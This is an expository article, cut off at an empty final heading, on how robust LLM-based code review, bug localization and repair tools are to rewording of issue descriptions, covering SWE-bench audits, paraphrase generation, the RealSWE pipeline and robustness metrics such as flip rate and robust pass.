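# Robustness of automated code review and bug detection to rewording of issue descriptions

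## Issue descriptions and the tools that read them

An issue description is a text that reports a fault in a program, in which case it is called a bug report, or asks for a change to the program. Software projects keep these descriptions in an issue tracker, such as the one on the code-hosting site GitHub. Traditionally other developers read them, but now the reader is often a tool built on a large language model (LLM). The tool takes in the description together with the code and returns the name of a faulty file, a corrected version of the code, or an opinion on someone else's correction. People who run into the same bug seldom describe it in the same words, and some of them have never seen the code. A tool is robust to rewording to the extent that its answer stays right when the same bug is described in different words.

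### Four tasks and the text each receives

Bug localization is the search for the code responsible for a reported bug. One long-standing approach treats this as document retrieval. *Towards Explorative IRBL* (2025) describes the bug report as the query, the project's source files as the documents, and the output as a list of files ranked by how likely each is to be faulty. Researchers check the list against the files that developers changed to fix the bug, which they identify by linking each report to its commit, the recorded change to the code (*Gotta catch 'em all! Towards File Localisation from Issues at Large*, 2025). This kind of search depends on vocabulary by design, and *Improving IR-based Bug Localization with Semantics-Driven Query Reduction* (2025) criticizes such methods for overlooking the semantics of the code, meaning what it does when it runs. Adding an LLM does not always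 fix this, because some newer tools let the model rank only a fixed shortlist from an initial search. If the reporter's wording keeps the right file off that shortlist, the model cannot rank it.

In issue repair, the tool must produce the correction itself. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) defines the input as an issue description and a repository (the project's full collection of code) and the output as a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The systems it surveys combine an LLM with a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model its tools and controls the run. Some systems follow an order of steps fixed in advance, while in a repair agent the model chooses each step based on what it has seen so far. With the scaffold mini-swe-agent, for instance, the model reasons about what to do, issues shell commands,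 reads their output and repeats. Unlike a keyword search, such an agent can run the program and check the description against its behavior.

In code review, a developer proposes a change and somebody else examines it before it enters the main codebase. The proposal, called a pull request, has its own title and description. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other background a reviewer may get: related issues, the history of the affected files, and a short summary of what changed and why. Automated reviewers receive similar material. Under the review prompt in *AACR-Bench* (2026), the model must pass the title and description to every subagent, a helper model that checks part of the change. Tests cannot grade the resulting review comments, so Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, compared models' comments with those that human engineers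 had left on 350 pull requests, and used another LLM to decide which ones matched. Given the changed lines and a short summary, eight models found 15% to 31% of the problems that the humans had flagged. In validation, the matching model reached a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so review scores include matching error that repair scores do not.

Vulnerability detection asks whether a piece of code, often a single function, contains a security flaw, and the answer is often a yes or no. The input may not include an issue description. For example, the prompt in *VulTriage* (2026) contains the code, notes on its structure, general security knowledge and an explanation of the code, all of which the system assembles itself. Other approaches add commits, issue reports and published security advisories, according to *Large Language Models at the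 Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026). Many experiments use PrimeVul, a dataset that includes pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one patched. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that pairs are used because a model that reasons about the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. However, *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports a manual check of PrimeVul samples which found that many lack the surrounding code needed to judge them reliably, so a wrong verdict is not always a failure to reason.

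### The parts of a bug report

An invented bug will serve as an example from here on. A billing program contains a function that divides an amount in cents among several payers:

```
def split_invoice(total, n):
    share = total // n
    return [share] * n
```

The operator `//` divides and throws away the remainder. For 1,000 cents and three payers, the function returns 333 three times, which adds up to 999, one cent short. A developer who knows the code files this report: "split_invoice drops a cent on uneven splits. split_invoice(1000, 3) returns 333, 333 and 333. The shares should add up to 1,000, with the extra cent on the first share."

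The report is short, but it has several parts that can be reworded separately. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) took a list of such parts from five earlier articles and marked them, character by character, in 441 real bug reports. The table gives shortened versions of their definitions alongside the invented report.

| Part | Content | Share of the 441 reports | In the invented report |
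|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The defect in general terms | 100% | "drops a cent on uneven splits" |
| Observed behaviour | What actually happened | 98% | "returns 333, 333 and 333" |
| Reproduction steps | How to make the failure happen again | 85% | The call with 1000 and 3 |
| Expected behaviour | What should have happened | 66% | The last sentence |
| Environment | Software versions, operating system, hardware | 48% | Absent |
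| Localization cue | Where in the code the fault lies | 18% name a function, 14% a line, 5% a file; 18% are vaguer | The name "split_invoice" |
| Suggested fix | A proposed correction | 19% in words, 9% as code | Absent |

Bruno and colleagues also marked links to other material, which appear in 46% of the reports, and temporary workarounds, which appear in 7%. They left everything else unmarked, such as a reporter's annoyance at a blocked release. Almost every report describes a symptom, while only a minority point to a place in the code or to a remedy. When a report suggests a fix, a tool may do well on it because the report already supplies much of the answer.

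### How a SWE-bench task works

Most experiments on repair agents use *SWE-bench* or one of its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the tests and kept only the pull requests where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

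1. The benchmark restores the repository to its state just before the developers' fix. For the invented bug, this is the version in which `split_invoice` still returns 333 three times.
2. The model receives the issue text and this snapshot. It sees neither the developers' own patch, known as the gold patch, nor the tests that will judge its work.
3. The model returns a patch.
4. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix; one of them might require `split_invoice(1000, 3)` to return 334, 333 and 333. Regression tests passed before the fix and must still pass.

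The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolution rate is the share of issues that a system resolves.

In SWE-bench, the issue text averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines. Martinez and Franch (2026) point out in *What's in a Benchmark?* that older repair benchmarks supply a test that exposes the bug, while SWE-bench does not. A repair agent can learn how the program behaves by running it, but it learns what the reporter wanted mainly from the description. The description also doesn't reliably lead to the files that need editing. Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, to pick files for the model to read, up to a limit of 27,000 tokens (word fragments). In almost half of the tasks, it picked none of the files that the developers had edited.

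Most scores in this field come from two later sets, both of which OpenAI audited in 2026. SWE-bench Verified dates from 2024, when OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. The 441 reports in the table above are the bug reports among these 500, and the rest are requests for features or restructuring. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them.

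The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that only passes with a particular implementation detail. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue text doesn't mention that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the issue text doesn't specify. One such task, from the algebra library SymPy, comes from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the description covers only one of them. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because a model had failed them. It comes to about 82 tasks, roughly a sixth of the full set of 500, 362 of which were not audited. The audit also found that models from three companies could reproduce fixes or task texts from memory.

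OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, assembled 1,865 harder tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. Each task gives the model a problem statement that annotators rewrote from the original issue, commits and discussion; a list of requirements written with the tests in view; and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests expect. When the models received only the problem statement, GPT-5's resolution rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the model hasn't been told which names to use.

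The additions did not solve the problem. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the public tasks, reports that software agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as before, and some were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Some misleading prompts pointed the model towards behaviour that the tests reject, and other prompts omitted requirements that the tests enforce. The earlier audit had treated such omissions as a fault in the tests, which it called "wide", and a mismatch between prompt and test can be classified either way.

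A test that rejects every correct patch does limited harm to a study comparing two wordings of the same task, because the task fails under both. The harm is greater when a correct patch's chance of passing depends on the wording. If the pylint issue had mentioned `get_annotation`, a new wording that left the name out could have turned a pass into a failure, even if the model understood the code equally well both times. Lax tests can hide a real effect by passing the poorer patch that a worse description produced.

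### Code or wording

The central question is whether a tool's answer depends on what the code does or on how the description is worded. Testing this requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. If the code stays the same and the description is reworded without changing its meaning, a tool that relies on semantics should give an equally correct answer. If the answer becomes wrong, the cause may be the wording or chance, since an agent can succeed and fail on identical text in different runs. Stability alone proves little, because a tool that has memorized the fix or always names the same file is also stable. The complementary check keeps the text and changes the code, as the PrimeVul pairs do. For example, given the old report and a repaired `split_invoice`, a tool that reads the code should find that no cent goes missing.

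Studies change issue descriptions in three ways, and a competent tool should not respond to all three the same way. Rewording keeps the meaning and the technical content. Information removal deletes one kind of content. False content adds a statement that contradicts the code or the real cause of the bug. A related problem in code review is framing, where the code stays the same but comes with text about, for example, who wrote it or what an earlier check concluded. Three variants of the invented report show why the three kinds of change need separate treatment.

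| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "split_invoice drops a cent on uneven splits. split_invoice(1000, 3) returns 333, 333 and 333. The shares should add up to 1,000, with the extra cent on the first share." |
| Plain language | "Splitting a bill three ways leaves a penny missing." |
| No expected behaviour | "split_invoice drops a cent on uneven splits. split_invoice(1000, 3) returns 333, 333 and 333." |
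| Blames the tax module | The original, followed by: "The cause is the tax module, which rounds the total down before the split." |

If the issue description omits the expected behaviour, a repair agent can still find the bug and detect that the shares fall short of the total, but it cannot determine who should pay the extra cent. If it gives the cent to the last payer, it returns 333, 333 and 334 and fails the hidden test. A good engineer given the same text might do the same. A lower score after information is removed is therefore evidence of reliance on wording only if the missing fact was available in the code or elsewhere in the repository.

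The tax version is different because the code contradicts it. The call in the report passes 1,000 directly to `split_invoice`, and the cent disappears even though no tax code runs. An agent that edits the tax module has followed the text despite contrary evidence it could have checked with one command.

The plain-language version is hard to classify. Any customer would call it the same complaint, and one who had never seen the code could hardly write it differently. But it omits the function name, which is a localization cue, as well as the exact call and the rule about the extra cent. This makes keyword search harder, because the code uses "invoice" where the customer writes "bill", and the two texts share at most the stem "split". A repair agent might need only a few extra steps if the repository has one obvious place where bills are divided. Under the strict definition, this version is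 mainly information removal, with some rewording. A pure rewording would read more like "When a total does not divide evenly, split_invoice comes out a cent short", and would also keep the call and the rule.

A researcher who wants to know how tools cope with ordinary users may reasonably reject the strict definition, because users do not supply function names and the aim is to test the way they write. Counting cues does not always settle the matter either. In the study by Bruno and colleagues, two annotators independently judged whether a report contained a given part. They agreed well on the environment (kappa 0.88) but much less on whether the report pointed to a function (0.34) or vaguely to an area of the code (0.27). If trained readers differ over whether a cue is present, they will also differ over whether a new wording has removed it.

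## How reworded descriptions are written and checked

An experiment on rewording needs two versions of an issue description that mean the same thing, and someone has to check this. Researchers produce new versions in many ways, from scrambling letters to asking a language model to write like a hurried user, and each method can damage the description differently.

### Same meaning, same answer

The logic of these experiments comes from software testing. As Terragni (2026) recounts in *From Untestable to Testable*, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Someone who has no idea what 4,817 squared is can still check that a program gives the same answer for −4,817. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni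 (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a metamorphic relation as an implication. For two inputs it reads:

$$R_i(x, x') \Rightarrow R_o(f(x), f(x'))$$

For a reworded bug report, *f* is the tool, *x* is the original report and *x′* is the reworded one. The input relation *R*ᵢ holds if the two texts mean the same, and the output relation *R*ₒ holds if the tool gives the same result for both. The test does not require known correct answers, which makes it attractive for tasks such as code review. *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair* (2024) describes itself as the first work to apply the method to program repair with LLMs.

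In the squaring example, both relations are exact. With language, somebody has to judge whether the input relation holds, and a wrong judgement produces a false alarm. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations and four language tasks, none of which involved code. The models violated the relation in 19% of the tests with synonyms, 17% of those with paraphrases and 16% of those with back-translations. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand, drawn from all the relations, and judged only 62% to be real faults. Most of the false alarms came from rewrites that changed the text too much, or changed it too little when the relation called for a different answer. One step meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned the "capital" of Chile into the "apitpul".

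Repeating a test does not reveal a bad rewrite. When Cho and colleagues reran the tests that reported violations nine more times, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad rewrites recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. A model's answer to a fair question may vary between runs, but a rewrite that changed the question is the same in every run. The tests also often miss wrong answers. In about 27% of them, the relation held although the model's answer to the original text was wrong.

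The output relation also has to be defined carefully. Two different patches can both repair `split_invoice`, so a repair agent's results must count as the same if they produce the same test outcomes, even when the code differs.

### Typos, synonyms and back-translation

The simplest methods change single characters. A typo in an ordinary word does little harm because anyone can still read "split_invoice drops a cent on unevn splits". The same edit inside a name or a number is more serious. The program has no function called `split_invioce`, so a search for that name finds nothing. If the edit deletes a zero from `split_invoice(1000, 3)`, the report is wrong, because `split_invoice(100, 3)` does not return 333 three times.

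Some character edits are invisible. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepWordBug, an attack that can replace the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter of the same shape. A developer would see nothing wrong with `split_invoice` after that change, but an exact search for the name would fail.

Word edits insert, delete or swap whole words. Deleting "uneven" from the invented report turns it into a claim that splits lose a cent in general, which is false because 1,000 cents divide evenly between two payers. Synonym replacement is a gentler word edit, but it depends on context. "Penny" can replace "cent" here, but "odd" is a poor substitute for "uneven" because a reader may take an odd split to be one with an odd number of payers, and 1,000 cents divide evenly among five. A thesaurus might also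 offer "stock" for "share", which is the wrong sense here. Even an accurate synonym for "share" reduces the lexical overlap, the vocabulary that the report and the code have in common, because `share` is a variable in the function.

Liu and colleagues altered short Python exercises using 34 methods of these kinds, some of which changed the code and others the task description. They then read a sample of 381 of the 38,692 altered exercises. Edits from one toolkit, ReCode, generally kept the meaning, but synonym and character edits from another, OpenAttack, sometimes did not. One replaced "moment" with "here and now". Liu and colleagues don't report how often the meaning changed, and they included every altered exercise in the evaluation. The models did particularly badly on word-level edits, which may be partly because some of those edits slightly changed the task.

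Back-translation rewords a text by translating it into another language and then back. Going through French could change the meaning of the invented report. The French word "cent" means a hundred as well as the coin, so "the extra cent" could return as "the extra hundred". "Share" could be translated as "action", which means a share in a company, and come back as "stock". French also uses the comma as a decimal mark, so "1,000" left unchanged in the French text would mean one rather than one thousand. A good translation system would avoid most of these errors, but a researcher who rewrites hundreds of reports still has to find the few it gets wrong.

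### The Copilot study of 2023

In an early study of code generation, *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) measured how often automatic rewording fails. They removed the bodies of 892 Java methods from open-source projects and asked GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant, to write each method again from the first sentence of its documentation. They then repeated the request with reworded sentences. These were requests for new code, not bug reports, but in both cases the reworded text has to keep the meaning of the original.

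The researchers wrote some of the rewordings themselves and generated the rest with PEGASUS, a neural network trained to paraphrase, and by back-translation through French. Two of the researchers independently judged every automatic paraphrase, and a third settled disagreements.

| Method | Same meaning | Different meaning | No usable paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 666 (74.7%) | 225 (25.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
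| Back-translation | 688 (77.1%) | 104 (11.7%) | 100 (11.2%) |

For most of the cases in the last column, back-translation returned the original sentence unchanged. Excluding these unchanged sentences, about 87% of its output kept the meaning, partly because it changes fewer words than PEGASUS does. The two judges disagreed on 11.9% of the PEGASUS paraphrases and 16.5% of the back-translations, although each text was only one sentence long.

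Mastropaolo and colleagues discarded the failures before testing Copilot. With the human paraphrases, Copilot wrote different code in 408 of the 892 cases (46%), though many of those differences didn't affect whether the code worked. With the original sentences, 112 methods passed their tests, compared with 122 with the paraphrases. Of the 136 methods that passed at least once, 98 passed with both wordings, 14 only with the original and 24 only with the paraphrase, so the result depended on the wording for 38 of them (28%).

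These figures are hard to attribute to wording alone, for two reasons. First, the researchers queried Copilot once for each description in each setting, so the 46% includes any variation that Copilot would have shown on identical text. Second, a single author wrote each human paraphrase while looking at the method's code, and no second person checked it. Someone who has just read `split_invoice` may write "loses the remainder" where the original mentioned only a missing cent, which adds information to the description.

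### Rewriting by a language model

Later studies often use an LLM for the rewriting. Cho and colleagues, for example, gave the model a short instruction to paraphrase the text and output nothing else. Unlike a synonym list, a model can rearrange a whole report and still leave the code alone. Asked to reword the invented report, it might produce this version, which keeps all the original information: "When a total does not divide evenly, split_invoice comes out a cent short. For example, split_invoice(1000, 3) returns 333, 333 and 333. The result should total 1,000, and the first share should carry the extra cent."

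The errors are harder to spot because the reworded description reads well. A model might shorten the last sentence to "The result should total 1,000", dropping the rule about the first share. Or it might add "because the division discards the remainder", which is true but gives the repair agent a diagnosis that the reporter didn't. An experimenter who checks only for contradictions will miss both changes.

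A researcher can also ask for a particular style. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) describes style along four dimensions: formality, sentence type, certainty and perspective. The table illustrates each one with remarks that could appear in a report about `split_invoice`.

| Dimension | A change that keeps the meaning | A change that alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | "drops a cent" becomes "eats a cent" | "drops a cent" becomes "messes up the split" |
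| Sentence type | "The shares should add up to 1,000" becomes "Make the shares add up to 1,000" | "Should the last payer get the extra cent?" becomes "Give the last payer the extra cent" |
| Certainty | "It seems to return 333 three times" becomes "It returns 333 three times" | "The tax module may be the cause" becomes "The tax module is the cause" |
| Perspective | "I get 333, 333 and 333" becomes "The result is 333, 333 and 333" | "It fails on my old laptop" becomes "It fails" |

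Certainty is the riskiest of the four to change in a bug report, because reporters often guess at causes. If the guess is wrong, more confident wording turns a tentative statement into a false one, and the experiment then tests how the agent responds to false content.

### How RealSWE makes its versions

RealSWE is a set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, with several descriptions of each task. Kim and colleagues wanted to vary a description's style and information separately. They point out that an earlier project, Saving SWE-Bench, changed both at once.

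To model how users write, the researchers used SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request from each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. More than half of these were not the user's own writing, mostly because another tool or agent had generated the text. Removing them left 718 requests, of which 87% were casual and 51% were commands, whereas the benchmark descriptions were mostly formal statements. The two groups did not differ consistently in certainty or perspective.

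The pipeline then processes each benchmark description with the model GPT-5.4.

1. **Classification.** The model labels the task a bug fix or a feature request. Two of the 1,231 tasks were neither, which left 1,229.
2. **Cleaning.** It removes headings and other text that came from GitHub's issue template and keeps everything the reporter wrote. A leftover heading can mislead the next step, because reporters don't always put under a heading what it asks for.
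3. **Sorting.** It assigns every line to one field without changing a character. A bug report has five fields: the problem, the desired behaviour, reproduction steps, environment and additional information. A feature request has three: the requested feature, the motivation and additional information. Code blocks and error traces stay whole.
4. **Rephrasing.** It rewrites each field in a casual, imperative, confident and impersonal style. The instructions tell it to leave code blocks, error messages, traces, version numbers and file paths exactly as they are.

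Because the model sorts the reporter's lines into fields without rewriting them, the researchers can later drop a field and know which of the reporter's words they removed. But some lines belong in more than one field. In the invented report, "split_invoice(1000, 3) returns 333, 333 and 333" gives both a way to reproduce the bug and the faulty output, which is part of the problem. If the model files the line under the problem, dropping the reproduction steps leaves the description unchanged.

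After rephrasing, the report might read: "Fix split_invoice, it drops a cent on uneven splits. split_invoice(1000, 3) returns 333, 333 and 333. Make the shares add up to 1,000 and put the extra cent on the first one." A version that keeps all the fields also differs from the original in layout and sometimes in order, because the pipeline removes the template headings and regroups the lines. For SWE-Bench Pro, the pipeline first merges the problem statement with the list of requirements. It leaves the expected function names in a separate document, which the agent receives unchanged.

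### What the checks can detect

To check the pipeline, two annotators independently examined 100 samples from each stage and resolved disagreements by discussion. For sorting and rephrasing, Kim and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judge every candidate task on a three-point scale, and compared its scores with the annotators'.

| Stage | Agreement between annotators | Comparison with their joint verdict |
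|---|---|---|
| Classification | 88% (kappa 0.75) | 95% of labels correct |
| Cleaning | 95–96% (weighted kappa 0.81–0.85) | 1% lost important user text; 2% kept substantial template text |
| Sorting | 92.7% (weighted kappa 0.62) | Judge's score matches in 97% |
| Rephrasing | 95% on information, 94% on intent | Judge's score matches in 99% |

Weighted kappa, unlike the ordinary kind, treats a near miss on the scale as less serious than a large one.

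The 99% for rephrasing is weaker evidence than it looks because the annotators gave none of the 100 rephrased tasks the lowest score, so the sample doesn't show whether the judge would detect a badly distorted one. The annotators marked one task down slightly for lost information, but the judge gave it full marks and marked down a different one. There was also one flawed task on meaning and intent, which the judge identified. The sample does suggest that GPT-5.4 rarely spoils a report when instructed to protect the technical content, though zero failures in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

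The scale is also lenient, because a rewrite that adds or omits something minor scores two out of three and stays in the set. To recognize that the rule about the first share is not minor, the judge would need to know that a hidden test enforces it, but the judge is given only the two texts. A program could at least check that all the protected items (names, numbers and error messages) from the original appear unchanged in the new version.

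Missing fields accounted for most of the reduction from 1,229 tasks to the final set. The researchers wanted to combine fields freely, so a description had to contain all of them, and only 302 did. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment. For these, the researchers took software versions and other details from the test container, and added them to the original descriptions too, to keep the comparison fair. This gave 403 candidates. The researchers then removed 22 based on the judge's scores, all for sorting errors rather than rephrasing errors, leaving 381 tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests).

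The invented report would not have qualified, because it does not describe an environment or give additional information. RealSWE therefore shows the effect of changing thorough reports, which may give an agent more information to use when one sentence becomes less clear. The selection does not favour easy tasks, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models Kim and colleagues tested, resolved 53.9% of the selected tasks in their original wording and 63.0% of the excluded ones. When the researchers changed only the style and kept every field, resolution rates changed little and in no consistent direction.

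### Searching for the worst wording

RealSWE rewrites each report in one new style, chosen because users write that way. An adversarial experiment searches for the wording that makes the tool perform worst. It generates a candidate, discards it if it fails the equivalence check, and otherwise runs the tool on it. It keeps the candidate with the worst result so far and can generate further candidates from it.

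Let *V*(*x*) be the set of rewordings of report *x* that pass the check, *c* the code, and ℓ the loss, which is 0 if the tool gets the task right and 1 if it doesn't. The search tries to find

$$L_{\text{worst}}(x) = \max_{x' \in V(x)} \ell(f(x', c))$$

A study that samples *k* valid paraphrases at random estimates an average instead:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell(f(x_j, c))$$

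Average loss and worst-case loss can differ widely. If a tool handles nine out of ten valid wordings of the `split_invoice` report, its average loss is 0.1 and its worst-case loss is 1. A random sample of three wordings will include a failure only 27% of the time, so a sample that small will usually make the tool look fully robust on this report. The average describes what a typical user can expect, provided that the sampled wordings resemble real ones, while the maximum shows whether any valid wording defeats the tool, however unlikely a user is to choose it.

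*Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which studied general prompts, found that one chat model's answers could score twice as high on quality for the best wording of a request as for the worst. It also explains that the worst wording is hard to find because a search has to make the model fail while preserving the request's meaning, and changes that make failure more likely also tend to alter the meaning.

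*SPARTA* (2025) runs such a search on models that mark the part of an image a sentence refers to. It represents the sentence as a list of numbers, changes the numbers and converts them back into text. With its two more detailed judging prompts, it counts a paraphrase as valid only if a language model scores it five out of five. RealSWE, by comparison, removes only rewrites with the lowest of three scores.

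The stricter rule makes sense for a search because a search tends to select rewrites that the equivalence check passed by mistake. Suppose 1% of the rewrites that pass have lost something important. A random sample of three would include such a rewrite about 3% of the time, while a set of 200 candidates would include at least one 87% of the time. The search is likely to select it, because a report missing a key fact is harder to act on, and the result then looks like a large failure of robustness. A person should therefore read the paraphrases the search selects, even when a model has judged all the others.

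With a repair agent, cost is a further obstacle. In the RealSWE experiments, each task cost about 34 cents with Claude Haiku 4.5. Running 100 wordings of all 381 descriptions once each would cost roughly 13,000 dollars, and one run per wording isn't enough. An agent that fails one time in ten on identical text will almost certainly fail at least once in 100 runs, so a search that runs each wording once would find a "worst wording" even if the wording had no effect.

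## How robustness to rewording is measured

Suppose a repair agent attempts the same 100 issues twice, once with the original descriptions and once with reworded ones. Researchers have several ways to reduce the two sets of passes and failures to a single number, and a tool that looks robust on one measure can look fragile on another. Some of the differences between the two sets would have appeared even if the descriptions had stayed the same.

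### Drops and flips

Let *S* be the resolution rate with the original descriptions and *S′* the rate with the reworded ones. The absolute and relative drops are

$$D_{\text{abs}} = S - S' \qquad\qquad D_{\text{rel}} = \frac{S - S'}{S}$$

A tool whose success rate falls from 60% to 48% after rewording has an absolute drop of 12 percentage points and a relative drop of 20%. A weaker tool that falls from 24% to 12% has the same absolute drop but a relative drop of 50%. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses the relative drop, called relative degradation, where 0 means no loss and 1 means complete failure.

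Averaging relative drops calculated for each item can mislead. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a score that rises from 0.1 to 0.8, which is a drop of −700%, while the reverse change is a drop of only 87.5%. The average of the two is about −306%, which looks like a large improvement even though the mean score is the same with both wordings. The relative drop is also undefined if the original score is zero and the new one is not. It is safer to calculate one drop from the overall rates and publish both rates with it.

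Either kind of drop also hides changes that cancel out. Let *L* be the number of issues that the tool solves only with the original text (losses), *G* the number that it solves only with the reworded text (gains), and *N* the number of issues. The flip rate *F* adds the losses and gains, while the absolute drop subtracts one from the other:

$$D_{\text{abs}} = \frac{L - G}{N} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{L + G}{N}$$

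In the Copilot study by Mastropaolo and colleagues, *L* was 14, *G* was 24 and *N* was 892. The pass rate rose by only 1.1 percentage points with the human paraphrases, but 4.3% of the methods flipped. Copilot failed 756 of the methods with both wordings, and the formula counts these as stable. Excluding them from the denominator raises the flip rate to 28%.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) also favors comparing a model's outputs across wordings rather than measuring the drop in score, because that drop is calculated from the same numbers used to measure performance. In its experiments with several robustness measures, the choice of measure made little difference to the trends.

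### The worst case and ReCode's measures

With several rewordings of each issue, a researcher can ask how many issues the tool solves under all of them. If *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 when the tool solves issue *i* with wording *j*, and 0 otherwise, the worst-case score over *s* wordings is

$$W_s = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{s} y_{ij}$$

One failure makes the product zero, so adding wordings can only lower the score.

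*ReCode* (2022), a benchmark for models that write short Python functions, builds three measures on this idea. Let *P* be the share of original prompts that the model solves. When the model writes one program for each version of a prompt, the measures are

$$\text{RP}_s = W_s \qquad \text{RD}_s = \frac{P - \text{RP}_s}{P} \qquad \text{RR}_s = \frac{C^- + C^+}{N}$$

Robust pass (RP) is the worst-case score, and robust drop (RD) is the relative drop from the ordinary score to RP. For robust relative (RR), *C*⁻ is the number of prompts the model solves in their original form but fails in at least one altered version, and *C*⁺ is the number it fails in their original form but solves in at least one altered version. With a single altered version, RR is the flip rate.

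If the model writes *n* programs for each version, *ReCode* counts the rounds *r*(*x*) in which the programs for all *s* versions of prompt *x* are correct. Robust pass then becomes

$$\text{RP}_s@k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n - r(x)}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that none of *k* randomly drawn rounds is fully correct. For *k* = 1, the expression in brackets equals *r*(*x*)/*n*.

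The best-scoring model can differ across the three measures. The table shows results for altered function descriptions on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, with the published rates converted back into counts.

| Model | Solved with the original text | Solved in every version | Robust drop | Robust relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B mono | 38 | 20 | 47% | 21% |
| CodeGen 16B mono | 50 | 21 | 58% | 35% |
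| GPT-J 6B | 20 | 6 | 70% | 11% |

Of the nine models in that comparison, CodeGen 16B scores best on robust pass, CodeGen 2B on robust drop and GPT-J on robust relative. GPT-J does well on robust relative because it solves so few problems, and the outcome never changes on a problem that the model always fails.

Requiring success on "every version" is also stricter than the usual *s* = 5 suggests. *ReCode* applies ten kinds of change to each description and makes five versions of each kind, so the model has to succeed 50 times. Five annotators compared a sample of altered prompts with the originals, and the majority found the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. With 50 versions of each prompt, some of the losses in the table may therefore come from rewordings that changed the task.

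Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, apply the three measures to Java, C++ and JavaScript with the same formulas, five versions per kind of change and one program per version. *ReCode* excludes chance by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token. Rabbi and colleagues also describe their approach as greedy, but they list a temperature of 0.2, which lets the model sometimes pick a less likely token, so chance can affect the scores. They also mention that some methods, such as back-translation, can produce the same text five times. The worst-case score then measures whether the model succeeds five times on one prompt. They argue that identical prompts do not affect their results, but a model that succeeds 90% of the time on a prompt will pass all five attempts only 59% of the time.

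They also report a softer score that requires three successes out of five. The same model would meet this requirement 99% of the time, so the score is much less sensitive to occasional failures. Java results on this score improved slightly after some of the changes to descriptions and function names.

### Ranked lists

Bug localization produces a ranked list instead of a pass or a failure. Let *r*ᵢ be the position of the first file on the list for report *i* that the developers really changed. Top-*k* accuracy is the share of reports for which that file is among the first *k*, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/*r*ᵢ:

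$$\text{Top-}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le k] \qquad\qquad \text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the right file does not appear, its reciprocal rank is 0. Suppose the tool ranks the billing file first when given the original report about `split_invoice` and fourth when given the plain-language version. Top-1 accuracy then falls from 1 to 0, top-5 accuracy stays at 1, and the reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.25.

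MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. A fall from first place to second lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, as much as a fall from second place off the list. A fall from 10th to 40th lowers it by only 0.075, although a developer reading down the list, or a model that sees only the first 20 files, would no longer find the right file. In a study of rewording, the best choice of *k* is the number of files that the next step in the process will read.

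### Chance variation between runs

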